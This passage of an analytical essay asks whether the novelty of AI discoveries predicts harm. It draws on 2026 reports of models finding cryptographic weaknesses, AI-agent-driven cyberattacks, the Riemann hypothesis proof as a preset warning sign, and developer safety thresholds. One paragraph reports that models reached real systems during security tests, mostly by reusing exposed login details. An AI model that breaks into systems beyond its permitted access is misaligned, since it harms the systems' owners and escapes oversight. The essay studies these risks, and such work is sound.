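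For some tasks, past attempts already provide the test. People have spent decades trying to break the most widely used cryptography, and cryptographers trust a system largely because it has survived these attempts. Failed attempts to solve famous open problems in mathematics provide the same kind of evidence. Most dangerous tasks have no such record, because few people have tried them and those who have don't publish their failures.

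### Whether novelty tracks harm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Two days earlier, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

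The four criteria give conflicting results in this case. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", so they are not novel by the derivability criterion. They are almost certainly novel by the reach criterion, at least compared with the work of cryptographers who publish. Outsiders can't apply the rule-change criterion because it requires seeing the idea, which the companies are keeping secret for good reasons.

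The potential harm is very large because banks, governments and ordinary websites all depend on cryptography, but little harm has occurred so far. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The eventual harm will depend on how quickly people replace the affected algorithms. The replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Whitehouse estimates that they already protect about 70% of internet traffic in the UK. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

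*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes similar findings from that July, when Anthropic researchers used Claude to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Anthropic called these substantial research advances, but they were harmless because they affected no system in use. The difference in danger between the July and December findings came largely from which systems people were using, and no novelty criterion measures that.

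Cyberattacks that autumn showed the opposite pattern, harm without novelty. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI agents with software designed to test an organisation's defences. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. But the agents worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned at once from their failures and cost little to run. They could find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

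AI systems had behaved in much the same way without an attacker directing them. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

The attacks didn't surprise experts either. In June the intelligence agencies of the US, the UK and three allies had warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) covers a speech on 3 November in which the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents. He said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now exploit old weaknesses on a vast scale. A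 safety test based on novelty or surprise would have missed a harm that officials were confidently predicting.

Novelty still deserves attention. OpenAI says that novel cyber operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. This is plausible for a single attack, because defenders prepare for what they have seen. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw in the autumn, though such practice would not prevent an attack on the mathematics of encryption. But total harm also depends on the number of attacks, and attackers have little reason to look for new methods while the old ones work.

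The developers' own policies are the best evidence that a catastrophe does not require discovery. A skeptic could reply that the autumn attacks were ordinary crime, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and that a catastrophe would be different. But Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons covers those with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and OpenAI counts help with known biological threats as a risk of severe harm. These are forecasts, and the companies could be wrong, but the danger they describe is that many more people could do what a few experts can already do.

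### Warning signs named in advance

Some people have tried to avoid defining novelty by naming a particular achievement and agreeing to worry if AI manages it. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that for three decades the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

Naming the sign beforehand prevents anyone from changing the standard later. It also answers a suspicion that Yudkowsky thinks was reasonable about earlier results, that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Nobody has to decide whether the proof is a recombination. A famous open problem works as a reach test that compares the AI with every mathematician who has tried the problem, in this case over the 167 years since Riemann stated it. The comparison is weaker because Alpöge guided the work, so it was a model and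 an expert together that succeeded.

However, the proof came late as a warning. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity eleven weeks before Alpöge and Claude finished, and attacks using AI had been rising since September. Miners used canaries because the birds reacted to the same gas as people, and sooner. Skill at number theory may not come before skill at breaking into computers, and in 2026 it seems to have come after. Forecasters also misjudged when the proof would come. In July the forecasting site Metaculus projected a solution in the 2040s, and a week before the proof it still projected 2035.

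Yudkowsky is more concerned about the method than the number theory. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium would not be weapons-grade, but the same process might enrich it to 90%. He thinks similar methods could also make AI better at making AI.

This depends on how far the methods transfer, which we can't learn from a proof alone. They may work less well where tests are slow and noisy, as they were in Epoch AI's experiment. Anthropic's November filing is more direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Progress in mathematics could still be an early sign of progress in other fields where checking is easy and reliable, such as finding flaws in software, though there we can test the dangerous skill itself.

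Hassabis's test, whether a system could derive general relativity from the physics of 1911, is also a sign specified in advance. Passing it would be impressive evidence of ability. But no system passed in 2026, and anyone who took this failure as evidence of safety would have been reassured even during that autumn's attacks.

A warning sign is also of little use unless someone has decided how to respond to it. As a warning sign, the Riemann hypothesis came with no agreed response. In April 2025, OpenAI defined Critical cybersecurity capability and said it would halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards. When Astra came close, OpenAI paused the work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI says it also delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.
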